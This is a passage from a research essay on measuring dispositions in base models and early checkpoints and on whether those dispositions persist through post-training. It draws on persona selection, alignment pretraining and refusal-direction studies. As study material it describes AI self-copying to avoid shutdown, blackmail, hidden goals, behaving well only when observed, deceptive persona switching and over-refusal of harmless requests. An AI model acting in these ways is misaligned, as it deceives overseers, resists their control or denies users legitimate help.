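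Mallen also concedes that the behavioural selection model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motivations, which may be their main cause. Motivations could change again during deployment, particularly if AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. Neither the base model nor the training record would then be enough to predict them.

Under this model, early evidence might be most useful for detecting dispositions that lead to the same rewarded behaviour as their rivals. Training does little to remove such a disposition, so it could persist even through a great deal of post-training. Tests of the released model would also be least likely to detect it.

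### How persistence limits the evidence

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate the strength of early evidence about a released model. Suppose half of all early versions have some trait, and a certain sign appears in 70% of the versions with the trait and 30% of those without it. Suppose also that post-training preserves the early state, whether the trait is present or absent, with probability r. Otherwise, the released model has a 50% chance of having the trait, regardless of its early state.

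Consider the released models that have the trait. A share r of them had it from the start, and the sign appeared in 70% of these. The remaining share, 1 − r, got it by a fresh draw. Their early versions were an even mixture of models with and without the trait, so the sign appeared in 50% of them. Altogether,

P(sign | trait in released model) = 0.7r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 + 0.2r.

For released models without the trait, the same reasoning gives 0.3r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5 − 0.2r. The likelihood ratio is therefore

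(0.5 + 0.2r) / (0.5 − 0.2r).

If the early test were perfect, so that the sign appeared in every version with the trait and in no others, the ratio would be (1 + r)/(1 − r). The table gives both.

| Persistence r | Ratio with the 70%/30% sign | Ratio with a perfect early test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column shows the highest ratio that any amount of testing on the early version can give. If r is 0.1, that limit is 1.22, because most of the uncertainty comes from later training.

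Even with weak persistence, an early sign may be more informative than a test that post-training has made almost uninformative. The early sign's ratio exceeds the 1.03 of the invented safety test in the first section once r is above about 0.04. At r = 0.5, the sign provides as much evidence as about 13 independent passes of that test. This comparison depends on both sets of invented numbers, and r would have to be higher for the sign to exceed a better test of the released model.

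The calculation also assumes that the early sign is related to the released model only through the early trait. This could be wrong if, for example, the sign also indicated how strongly a model would respond to post-training. The assumption of even odds matters less. If only 10% of early versions had the trait, and fresh draws also produced it 10% of the time, the ratio at r = 0.5 would be 1.63 instead of 1.50. Seeing the sign would then raise the probability of the trait in the released model from 10% to about 15%.

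It is less realistic to assume that good and bad dispositions are equally persistent, because developers try to preserve the good ones and remove the bad ones. Suppose that half of all early versions have a bad disposition and that post-training removes it in 80% of them, while 5% of the good versions turn bad. Without any early evidence, 12.5% of released models would be bad. After a warning sign with the same 70% and 30% rates, 15.5% would be. The warning would be real evidence, but about 84% of the models that showed it would be good at release.

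Post-training could also reverse a trait. A base model that readily gave dangerous advice might receive so much corrective training that it became more cautious than a model that had seemed harmless from the start. If post-training preserves the early state with probability a, reverses it with probability b, and otherwise draws a new state at random, then with even odds the formula still holds with r = a − b. If training preserves the state in 50% of models and reverses it in 30%, r is 0.2 and the ratio is only 1.17. If reversal is more common than preservation, r is negative and the early sign becomes evidence against the trait. Someone who doesn't know which is more common can't tell whether the sign should raise or lower their estimate.

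## Measuring the dispositions of a model that only continues text

The persistence calculation assumed that researchers can observe a sign that appears more often in early versions with a trait than in those without it. Such a sign is hard to get from a base model, because the model only continues text, and a question on its own could begin many kinds of document. Even a released model can behave this way without its usual chat formatting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that Claude Opus 4.6, given only "Please write me a poem about cats", continued the words as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file. A researcher therefore has to write a text whose natural continuation reveals the disposition.

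### Four ways to put a question

The most direct way to measure a base model's dispositions is to format the prompt as a transcript. The researcher writes the label "User", a request and the label "Assistant", and the model continues with what an assistant would plausibly write.

Worked examples make the continuation more predictable. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 researchers put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the real request. Such examples produce more usable answers, but they already portray a helpful character, so the answers no longer show which character the model would have written without them. Examples can also establish a character indirectly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave base models 90 to 102 harmless biographical details about a historical figure, such as the name of his dog, and then asked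 for the speaker's name.

A story about a third person avoids the assistant format. In one story that Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model completed, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David protects his own chances by giving her a lukewarm reference. A researcher could replace David with an AI system, but one betrayal would be weak evidence about the model's dispositions because stories that begin like this often end in betrayal.

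The fourth way is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to particular answers, without having it generate any text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) turns questions about favourite animals into openings such as "My favorite animal is the" and measures the probability of each animal's name, averaged over 50 openings. The same method can be used with whole answers. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of responses, one better than the other, and counts how often the base model gives the better one a higher probability. Comparisons of whole answers need to account for length, because every additional token lowers the probability of the answer.

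*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with two lettered options to test for misalignment. Each text describes a dilemma, addresses the reader as an AI, lists an aligned and a misaligned action, and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be A or B.

### One question worked through

For example, a question might describe an AI system that learns its operator will shut it down tonight and can either finish its handover notes or copy itself to another server. The researcher asks the question twice, swapping the order of the options, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the two answer letters.

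| Order of the options | P(A) | P(B) | Share for copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = notes, B = copy | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.60 = 30% |
| A = copy, B = notes | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 / 0.60 = 75% |

The two letters together have a probability of 0.60 in both cases. The researcher leaves out the other 0.40, which belongs to tokens that are not answers. If those tokens had 0.98, the comparison would be based on only the remaining 0.02.

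The model would seem to lean towards the notes if we used only the first order, and away from them if we used only the second. The average is 52.5%, which is close to indifference. The model mainly prefers whichever option comes first, since A receives 70% in one order and 75% in the other.

Averaging a model's answers over both option orders cannot reveal its preferences if it chooses only by position. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models with seven or eight billion parameters on survey questions. All three picked the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The researchers concluded that these answers did not express value preferences and left them out of their analysis. If each question had two options and was asked in both orders, such a model would average about 50% for each option, the same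 as a model that was indifferent between them. A study should therefore report the difference between the two orders along with the average.

Tice and colleagues turned each question into eight prompts, using four wordings and both orders of the answer options. Under most of these prompts, their base models favoured the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. The researchers had added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining to make the format familiar, which probably helped keep the split close to even.

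### Checking that the model can follow the question

A model can also give a misleading answer because it does not understand what the options mean. Tice and colleagues trained one model on text with most discussion of AI removed. On a personality questionnaire that addressed it as an AI, it scored higher on narcissism and similar traits than a model trained on unfiltered text. Its answers were closer to random, which they attributed to a poor understanding of how an "AI system" should behave, and they did not conclude that it had a darker character.

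A separate comprehension check would help tell these cases apart. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) contains a suitable format, although the paper uses it for training. The prompt states a principle, says that the question is not about the model's own preference, and asks for the option that fits the principle better. Each question is repeated with the opposing principle and with the options in reverse order.

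The result of such a check can change the meaning of a score considerably. Suppose that a model understands a share u of the questions and guesses on the rest, and that it chooses the misaligned option in a share m of those it understands. Then

recognition accuracy = u + (1 − u)/2

misaligned answers = um + (1 − u)/2.

If a model recognises the misaligned option 60% of the time, and guesses when it doesn't understand a question, then it understands 20% of the questions (u = 0.2). An overall rate of 45% misaligned answers then implies that it picks the misaligned option on 25% of the questions it understands (m = 0.25). If it recognises the option 95% of the time, u is 0.9 and the same 45% implies an m of about 0.44. Without the recognition check, the two models would be indistinguishable. The calculation is simplified, since real models may partly understand a question, but it shows why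 rates near 50% on two-option questions need particular care.

### Does a base model have dispositions at all?

Even a base model that understands every question perfectly may have no dispositions of its own, since it can write a convincing saint or murderer depending on the preceding text. On this objection, a blackmail letter from a base model is a prediction of what a character would write, and doesn't show that the model itself is disposed to blackmail.

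An experiment by Marks and colleagues supports the objection to some extent. They wrote a text in which a human tells an assistant that a coin flip will decide its next task, with heads meaning a calculation about dice and tails meaning a script for poisoning a city's water. The text broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations, it consistently gave the higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%, as expected if it was only predicting a coin flip. But the human was speaking at that point, so the result does not show what the base model would have written for the assistant.

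The prompt has a large influence even after post-training. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five released models with five personas, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate", and scored the 25 combinations for value alignment. The persona explained 79% of the variation in scores, and the underlying model explained 21%. A base model has not been trained towards one standard persona, so the prompt could well account for a larger share.

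### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, accept much of the objection. They agree that it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the language model itself, but they consider it reasonable to attribute them to a character the model writes. The character that matters for a released product is the Assistant, whose lines the model fills in.

*The persona selection model* formally describes pretraining as teaching a distribution over characters, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training treats each example as evidence, raising the weight of characters who would have given the approved answer and lowering the weight of the others. The conversation so far can further shift the resulting distribution.

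If this is right, the base model's distribution is worth measuring whether or not it counts as a disposition of the model, because post-training starts from it. Tice and colleagues call the relevant part the alignment prior, which is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a given persona.

An example with invented numbers shows how the updating works. Suppose the base model gives a 70% probability to an honest and competent Assistant, 20% to a sarcastic one and 10% to a malicious one. A training example then shows the Assistant slipping a security flaw into a user's code. Suppose the honest character would do this 1% of the time, the sarcastic one 5% and the malicious one 20%. Multiplying each character's initial probability by its chance of inserting the flaw, then rescaling so the results sum to 100%, gives 19%, 27% and 54%, which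 makes the malicious character the most likely.

This would explain why training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It would also explain why this does not happen when the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code. All three characters might comply with such a request, so the example would hardly favour any of them.

Post-training would not change the relative weight of two characters who both give every approved answer, such as an honest Assistant and one who behaves well only when observed. The same is true of equally rewarded motivations in the behavioural selection model. A researcher could in principle measure the characters' relative weight in a base model, but this could be very difficult because both might also give identical answers to the researcher's questions.

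Some observations favour this account. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is the standard example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, and post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded it. Because the opening words presupposed a secret goal, the result is evidence about where the stated goal came from, not about whether the model had one. Marks and colleagues also cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal feature controlling harmful answers after narrow training. The feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

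The account's proponents acknowledge that it may be incomplete. They describe a model that has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. If post-training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to write as Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system deceives the user. A study of the base model would find the two honest characters but not the switching rule, which post-training creates later.

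They also expect that much more post-training would make models less like their base models. Networks that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone pursue a goal very effectively without any characters to draw on.

### Criticisms of human-like interpretations

Other researchers doubt that outputs like these justify any talk of motives. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and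 unjustified descriptions of models in mental terms. They still take the risk of scheming seriously and want better methods for studying it.

The distinction between propensity and capability is useful for base models. A well-written blackmail letter shows that the model can write one, but it shows a propensity only if the model produces it where other continuations would have been just as natural.

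Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested how much measured rates of misalignment depend on researchers' choices. They scored the same model outputs with different AI judges and scoring rules, and the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on unpopular tastes in art and design, which should be harmless, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study that found a 6% rate after training on harmful data would therefore need to explain why it attributes that rate to the harm in the data. Many studies of this kind use only about 50 questions.

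Reading the probabilities of fixed answers avoids the problem of unreliable judges, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanations that Gupta and colleagues list, which include role-play, confusion about the instructions and a tendency to finish the task. For a released assistant, role-play is an alternative to the explanation that the model has a real goal, but for a base model, under the persona selection model, the role is itself what we are studying.

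The study then needs a control, such as the same scenario with a human employee in the AI's place, to test whether the result is specific to the AI character. If the employee resorts to blackmail in 40% of continuations and the AI in 42%, the plot explains nearly all of the AI's rate. If the figures are 10% and 42%, the model has probably learned something about AIs in particular.

### Abrupt changes between neighbouring checkpoints

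Even with careful prompts, the results would be misleading if they depended on when the developer saved the checkpoint. Wen and colleagues found that results can depend on this. They tested checkpoints from two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Apertus, another open model, on tasks in which a superficial pattern competes with the real solution.

In one arithmetic test, the prompt contains worked subtractions and additions whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem breaks the sequence. After answers of 1, 2 and 3, for example, a model that follows the pattern answers "68 − 60" with 4, and a model that does the sum answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, OLMo3-32B, scored as follows:

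| Pretraining so far | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion tokens | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion tokens | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion tokens | 81.7% |

Someone who had only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the model could not do this task at all.

Two of their results bear more directly on dispositions. When the prompt supplied biographical details about Hitler, OLMo3-32B named him about 90% of the time at every checkpoint from 2 trillion tokens onwards. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, moved between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. So the model could reliably identify a character even when it couldn't reliably write as him.

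The researchers also fine-tuned many checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured how much the probability of misaligned answers changed. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly over pretraining. In terms of the persona selection model, the same evidence shifted the distribution over characters towards a worse one at some checkpoints but not at others. Wen and colleagues suspect that the internal link between insecure code and bad behaviour breaks and recovers during training, though they have not shown this directly.

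They checked several ordinary explanations:

- **Noise.** Scores on ten common benchmarks stayed stable over the same period. The main results average four random seeds, and nearly all of them use the probabilities of fixed answers, so failures to follow the format cannot explain the swings.
- **Choice of metric.** A count of right and wrong answers can jump when the underlying probabilities change only a little. The swings remained when the researchers plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one.
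- **Optimisation dynamics.** Training might bounce the weights around so that any single step could flip the result. The researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step, even with a very large step size, and the probabilities hardly changed.

They also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which should cancel short-lived fluctuations. This reduced the swings in the arithmetic test but did not remove them.

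The researchers attribute the sudden changes to general and superficial solutions competing for limited capacity, with the most recent training data influencing which prevails. In a small experiment on the arithmetic test, they continued pretraining with data selected to favour one type of solution, and the results stabilised in the intended direction. Larger models solved the tasks properly more often but showed the same sudden changes on harder tasks.

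The differences can survive later training. Wen and colleagues gave identical post-training to two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, then tried to get harmful answers by writing the first words of the answer for the model. The model from the earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness to this attack, and the model from the later one scored 21%. They chose this pair because one checkpoint did consistently well on their tests and the other badly, so two random checkpoints would probably differ less.

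These tests may also exaggerate how unstable dispositions are. Wen and colleagues designed them so that two solutions compete closely, and a disposition with no close rival might vary much less. The tests also left out midtraining. Tice and colleagues measured misalignment after every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining and found that most of their models reached their final rates early. But one model's rate fell sharply at the start of midtraining, and they could not explain why.

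### How many checkpoints and prompts a claim needs

The number of checkpoints needed depends on the claim, but how much the model's behavior varies between checkpoints gives a rough guide. If a model behaves unusually at a share q of its checkpoints, the chance that none of n widely spaced checkpoints shows the unusual behavior is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 20%, that chance is 80% with one checkpoint and 33% with five. Bringing it below 5% takes 14 checkpoints, or 29 if q is 10%. Checkpoints so close together that they share a temporary state count as one.

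A claim that a pretraining run tends to produce some disposition therefore needs roughly 15 to 30 checkpoints. A claim about one particular base model depends mainly on that model's own checkpoint, because post-training starts from it rather than from an average of checkpoints. Testing five neighbouring checkpoints would show whether the result is temporary. If they all agree with it, the behaviour is unlikely to change at every second checkpoint, although rarer changes remain possible. A claim about a training method in general needs several separate runs, since all the checkpoints of one run share the same data. Separate runs take a lot of computing. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip.

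The number of prompts matters less than how different they are. Wen and colleagues compared checkpoints on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels, and results on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.43. The correlation between sentiment and topic questions was close to zero, while paraphrases of the same set were strongly correlated. A researcher who rewords one scenario a hundred times therefore learns much more about that scenario than about the disposition.

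Under a standard formula from survey statistics, if each scenario appears in k forms whose answers have a correlation of ρ, then N prompts are equivalent to N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 40 scenarios in eight forms each and an assumed ρ of 0.7, the 320 prompts are equivalent to about 54 independent ones, so a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 280 scenarios. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* reflect only the variation between the eight forms, not how much the result would change with other scenarios, although the study's 4,174 questions make this less of a concern.

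Testing a base model and five neighbouring checkpoints on 280 scenarios, each in eight forms, would require about 13,400 readings. Each reading takes little compute because it needs only the probabilities of one next token. Writing 280 scenarios that really differ is harder, as is obtaining the neighbouring checkpoints, which few developers publish.

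## How base models are already shaped before post-training

The proposal to study early versions of a model assumes that developers have not yet rewarded them for approved behaviour. This is narrowly true of most base models, because pretraining and midtraining only teach a model to predict text. But developers choose the text, and some of it shows an assistant behaving as they would like, so a base model can learn approved behaviour by imitation before anyone rewards it.

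### Filtering and choosing the text

Most developers remove some text before training the model. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's model for businesses, describes dropping web domains known for sexual content or child abuse, then using a classifier to remove low-quality pages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual material and personal data, as well as plans for filters aimed at individual harms. *Apertus* (2025), a report on the open model of the same name, describes filtering out toxic content and excluding every website that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025.

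Developers also decide how often the remaining text appears in training. The *Olmo 3* team trained many tiny models on different mixtures of text, used their benchmark results to predict the best mixture, and repeated the highest-quality web pages up to seven times. The chosen mixture contained far more science and software writing than the raw web. The team chose it to improve capability, but it also changed which kinds of people the model learned to write as.

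The same team tried five major rounds of candidate mixtures for midtraining. They tested the resulting models again after some SFT, so the recipe depended partly on how well a base model responded to post-training. This selection was weak, because choosing one of five candidates can make a trait at most five times as likely as in a single candidate, and the tests at this stage mostly concerned mathematics, code and knowledge. The team also ran many smaller trials, including more than 80 for mathematics alone, so the total number of choices was larger.

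### Text written by earlier assistants

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI assistants have written a growing share of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from a public web archive and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so a developer who favours prominent sites would collect less AI text.

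Much of this text is probably ordinary web copy, which would teach a model how an assistant writes more than how it behaves. Developers also use assistants to write training text. For Olmo 3, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote examples of reasoning. All three models had already been post-trained. Not every developer does this. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a conference talk, describes a recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 that excludes other models' outputs and filters them out of web pages.

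People's writing about AI also shapes a base model. Its training data includes news reports about polite chatbots and novels about treacherous machines, and experiments by Tice and colleagues show that changing the amount of such writing can change how the model behaves.

### Instructions and answers in midtraining

Midtraining brings a base model closest to post-training. The published recipe for Olmo 3 shows what its 100 billion tokens of midtraining contained:

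| Kind of text | Share |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 19.2% |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% |

The last three rows add up to about 28 billion tokens, only about 0.5% of the model's training data, but they came near the end of training. The Olmo 3 team cite evidence that models memorise most strongly at that point, so they concentrated on removing test questions from this stage.

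About 1.1 billion of the instruction tokens came from Tülu 3, a dataset made for SFT. The team included it to prepare the model for post-training, and replaced its special chat markers with blank lines. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore already trained on some SFT examples.

However, instruction data does not necessarily teach a model to refuse. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, in the midtraining pool for the earlier OLMo 2. Yet *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found little refusal in the smallest OLMo 2 base model, while its post-trained versions refused nearly all the selected harmful prompts.

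Outsiders can make such counts for only a few models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) notes that the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest open releases typically come without their training data or recipes. Apertus is an exception, because its developers published the code that rebuilds its training data, so anyone can inspect that data. The same report says they have since pretrained the models on another 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so a study has to specify which version it used.

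Companies often describe their training data only in very general terms. Willison quotes a statement from Thinking Machines Lab, which released an open model called Inkling, that its services used public internet content, public data repositories and some third-party datasets. Readers can't tell from that description whether a model was trained on a billion tokens of assistant dialogue or none. Reports that list the filtered categories, such as those for Command A and Beam, are more useful, but someone interpreting a base model's good behaviour also needs to know what the developer added.

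### Pretraining text written for safety

Some researchers deliberately add examples of approved behaviour to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) takes web pages that a classifier rated as significantly harmful and rewrites them as dialogues in which a "User" makes a harmful request and an "Assistant" politely refuses and explains why. A researcher who later tests a base model trained on these dialogues with a "User" and "Assistant" transcript would be using the format in which it learned to refuse.

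*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular passages of reflection on safety to the pretraining text. On a test designed to draw out harmful completions, run before any supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary base model failed 9.89% of the time. The models trained with reflection failed 2.92% of the time, or 1.01% in a variant with added hints.

Models that learn to refuse may also refuse harmless requests. The paper describes a model called SafeLM that declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because this was "not appropriate". A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, unless the test includes both.

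### Refusal in base models

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, although researchers long assumed that models learned to do so only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) with a chat model built from each. They wrote 100 harmful requests as chat transcripts and counted answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

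The researchers then asked whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 32 harmful requests and for 32 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, r, is the refusal direction. They used it in two ways:

- To induce refusal, they added a multiple of r to the base model's activations at one layer of the network.
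- To remove refusal, they subtracted from the activations, at every layer, whatever part pointed along r.

In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and many harmless ones too. Removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these base models already had.

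The two models might have acquired that mechanism from ChatGPT's answers, since both are newer than ChatGPT. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developer had filtered unsafe text from the model's pretraining data. They also said that Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, was pretrained partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models.

All of LLaMA 1's web data dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model can learn to refuse without training on any chatbot's answers. One commenter suggested that base models refuse because they predict what a human assistant would do, and human assistants also turn down harmful instructions.

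But LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, the chat model built from it, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction to LLaMA 1 made it refuse more often, but when the direction came from LLaMA 1 itself, the model often responded that it did not understand the request or could not fulfill it. Removing the direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. Removing Vicuna's own direction suppressed its refusals, but removing LLaMA 1's direction from Vicuna did not. Post-training had apparently added a partly new refusal mechanism to Vicuna, whereas Qwen and Gemma already had something like their chat models' mechanism before post-training.

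A comparison with one older model isn't enough to show that chatbot text caused the difference, because LLaMA 1 was also less capable and sometimes just repeated the request. The refusal rate can also depend on the prompt. In a later test, Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain transcript and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful, polite assistant.

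Work since 2024 has found very different rates across base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5% for a Qwen model, 47.5% for a LLaMA model and 29.5% for a Ministral model. The studies used different prompts, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

The 2025 paper also tested the reverse transfer, from base model to chat model, which is the one that matters for predicting a released model. Removing the base model's refusal direction from the Llama 3.1 chat model lowered its refusal rate only from 98% to 95%, while removing the chat model's own direction lowered it to 1%. Tests on the Qwen and Gemma models from the 2024 study led to the same conclusion. A chat model's refusal mechanism can therefore work in its base model even though the direction found in the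 base model is weak evidence of how the chat model refuses.

Part of the problem may be that the method did not locate refusal well in the Llama base model, since removing the direction it found there lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%. A direction that separates true statements from false ones did carry over from base to chat models with little loss. How much can be learned about a chat model from its base model could therefore depend heavily on the trait.

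### Imitation compared with reward

Rewarding a badly disposed model can teach it to pass a test without changing its disposition. Pretraining instead trains the model to predict each document, including documents in which people lie or hurt one another, and doesn't reward good conduct in itself.

Imitation can still spoil a particular test if the model has read many similar questions with approved answers. Take the invented early test from the first section, which a model passes 70% of the time if its disposition is good and 35% if it is bad. Now suppose that on a share s of the prompts the model repeats a learned, approved answer whatever its disposition. The likelihood ratio of a pass becomes

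(s + 0.7(1 − s)) / (s + 0.35(1 − s)).

The ratio for a failure is 0.3(1 − s) / 0.65(1 − s), in which the (1 − s) cancels out.

| Share of learned answers, s | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.46 |

With these numbers, imitation would have to supply about 91% of the answers before a pass became as uninformative as in the invented test of a released model, where the ratio was 1.03. As this share, s, rises, failures become rarer, but each one remains equally strong evidence. A failure by a partly shaped base model therefore deserves more weight than a pass. This assumes that learned answers always pass and are equally common in well-disposed and badly disposed models.

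The value of s depends on the test. For plain harmful requests, it may be close to 1 in a model like the Qwen model that refused 97.5% of them, so we learn almost nothing when it passes. The value is probably lower for a long story about an agent with access to a company's email, because fewer documents show an approved response to such a situation.

Imitation might also change the disposition itself. A base model trained on many stories about honest AIs may become more likely to write an honest AI character in new situations. A test of that model would then be accurate and would still help predict the released model's behavior, but the researcher could no longer say how the model would have behaved without the developer's influence.

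Reward can also affect a base model indirectly, through training data written by earlier assistants. If reward taught an earlier assistant to flatter users, its text may contain flattery, and a base model trained on enough of that text can learn to flatter too. A base model can therefore have faults that originated in reward, even if it was never directly trained with reward.

### Models trained only on older text

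A cleaner comparison would use a model that has never read an assistant's output. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, mostly books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of compute. Both base models are available in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection, so outsiders can run the comparison themselves.

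In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text with a 1913 cut-off.

Training on older text made Talkie considerably less capable. It did about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy but worse on average, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. When given example programs, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Poor scans are part of the reason for its weaker performance. In a controlled experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

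The models are also not completely separated from modern text. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because the date filters missed some documents. Post-training adds much more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first training examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in their instruction data to the vocabulary of historical sources, which should keep out modern terms but not necessarily modern ideas of how an assistant behaves. The base models are therefore more useful for this comparison than the chat versions.

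Levine and colleagues compared the twins on capability, so the experiment on dispositions remains to be done. A researcher could rewrite the blackmail scenario around a clerk who opens his employer's letters, then compare how often the clerk resorts to blackmail in each base model's continuations. A difference would be hard to attribute to chatbot text alone, because the twins' sources are also separated by decades of change in manners, laws and fiction. The scenario also could not feature an AI, since the 1930 model's training text contains hardly anything about AI beyond stories about mechanical men.

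Web text collected before late 2022 would avoid much of this problem. It includes writing about computers and email and a great deal about AI, but almost no text by chat assistants. Comparing two models with the same architecture and computing budget, one trained on that text and the other on a similar mixture from 2026, would come much closer to isolating the influence of assistants, although public discussion of AI also changed in those years.

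## Experiments that change pretraining and test the model after post-training

Comparing two base models can show how their training text affects them, but not whether the effect remains in the released model. To find out, a researcher can pretrain several models on text that differs in one known respect, give them all the same post-training, and test them before and after.

When two models are trained the same way except for their pretraining text, any difference between the finished models must come from that text or from chance. Testing a single base model and the assistant built from it is less informative. If both often choose to deceive an operator, the disposition may have persisted through post-training, or post-training may have removed it and then taught it again. Comparing released models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either, because their post-training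 also differs.

The difference that remains after post-training also gives an estimate of persistence (r in the earlier formula). Suppose one base model picks the misaligned option on 50% of questions and another on 20%, and identical post-training lowers these rates to 25% and 10%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, so persistence is 0.5. If the rates fell to 35% and 5%, the gap would still be 30 points and persistence would be 1, even though both models had improved.

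The main obstacle is cost. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) rejected this design for their own study as costly and unrealistic. Tice and colleagues could use it because their models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters and about $35,000 each.

### Four models with different text about AI

The four main models in *Alignment Pretraining* each had 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text and 50 billion of midtraining. Only the material about AI differed:

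- The ordinary model trained on the text as it stood.
- For the filtered model, a list of blocked terms removed documents that discussed AI, along with those that portrayed robots and other intelligent non-human beings negatively. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers filled the space with repeats of what remained.
- The third model trained on the ordinary text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs choose misaligned actions.
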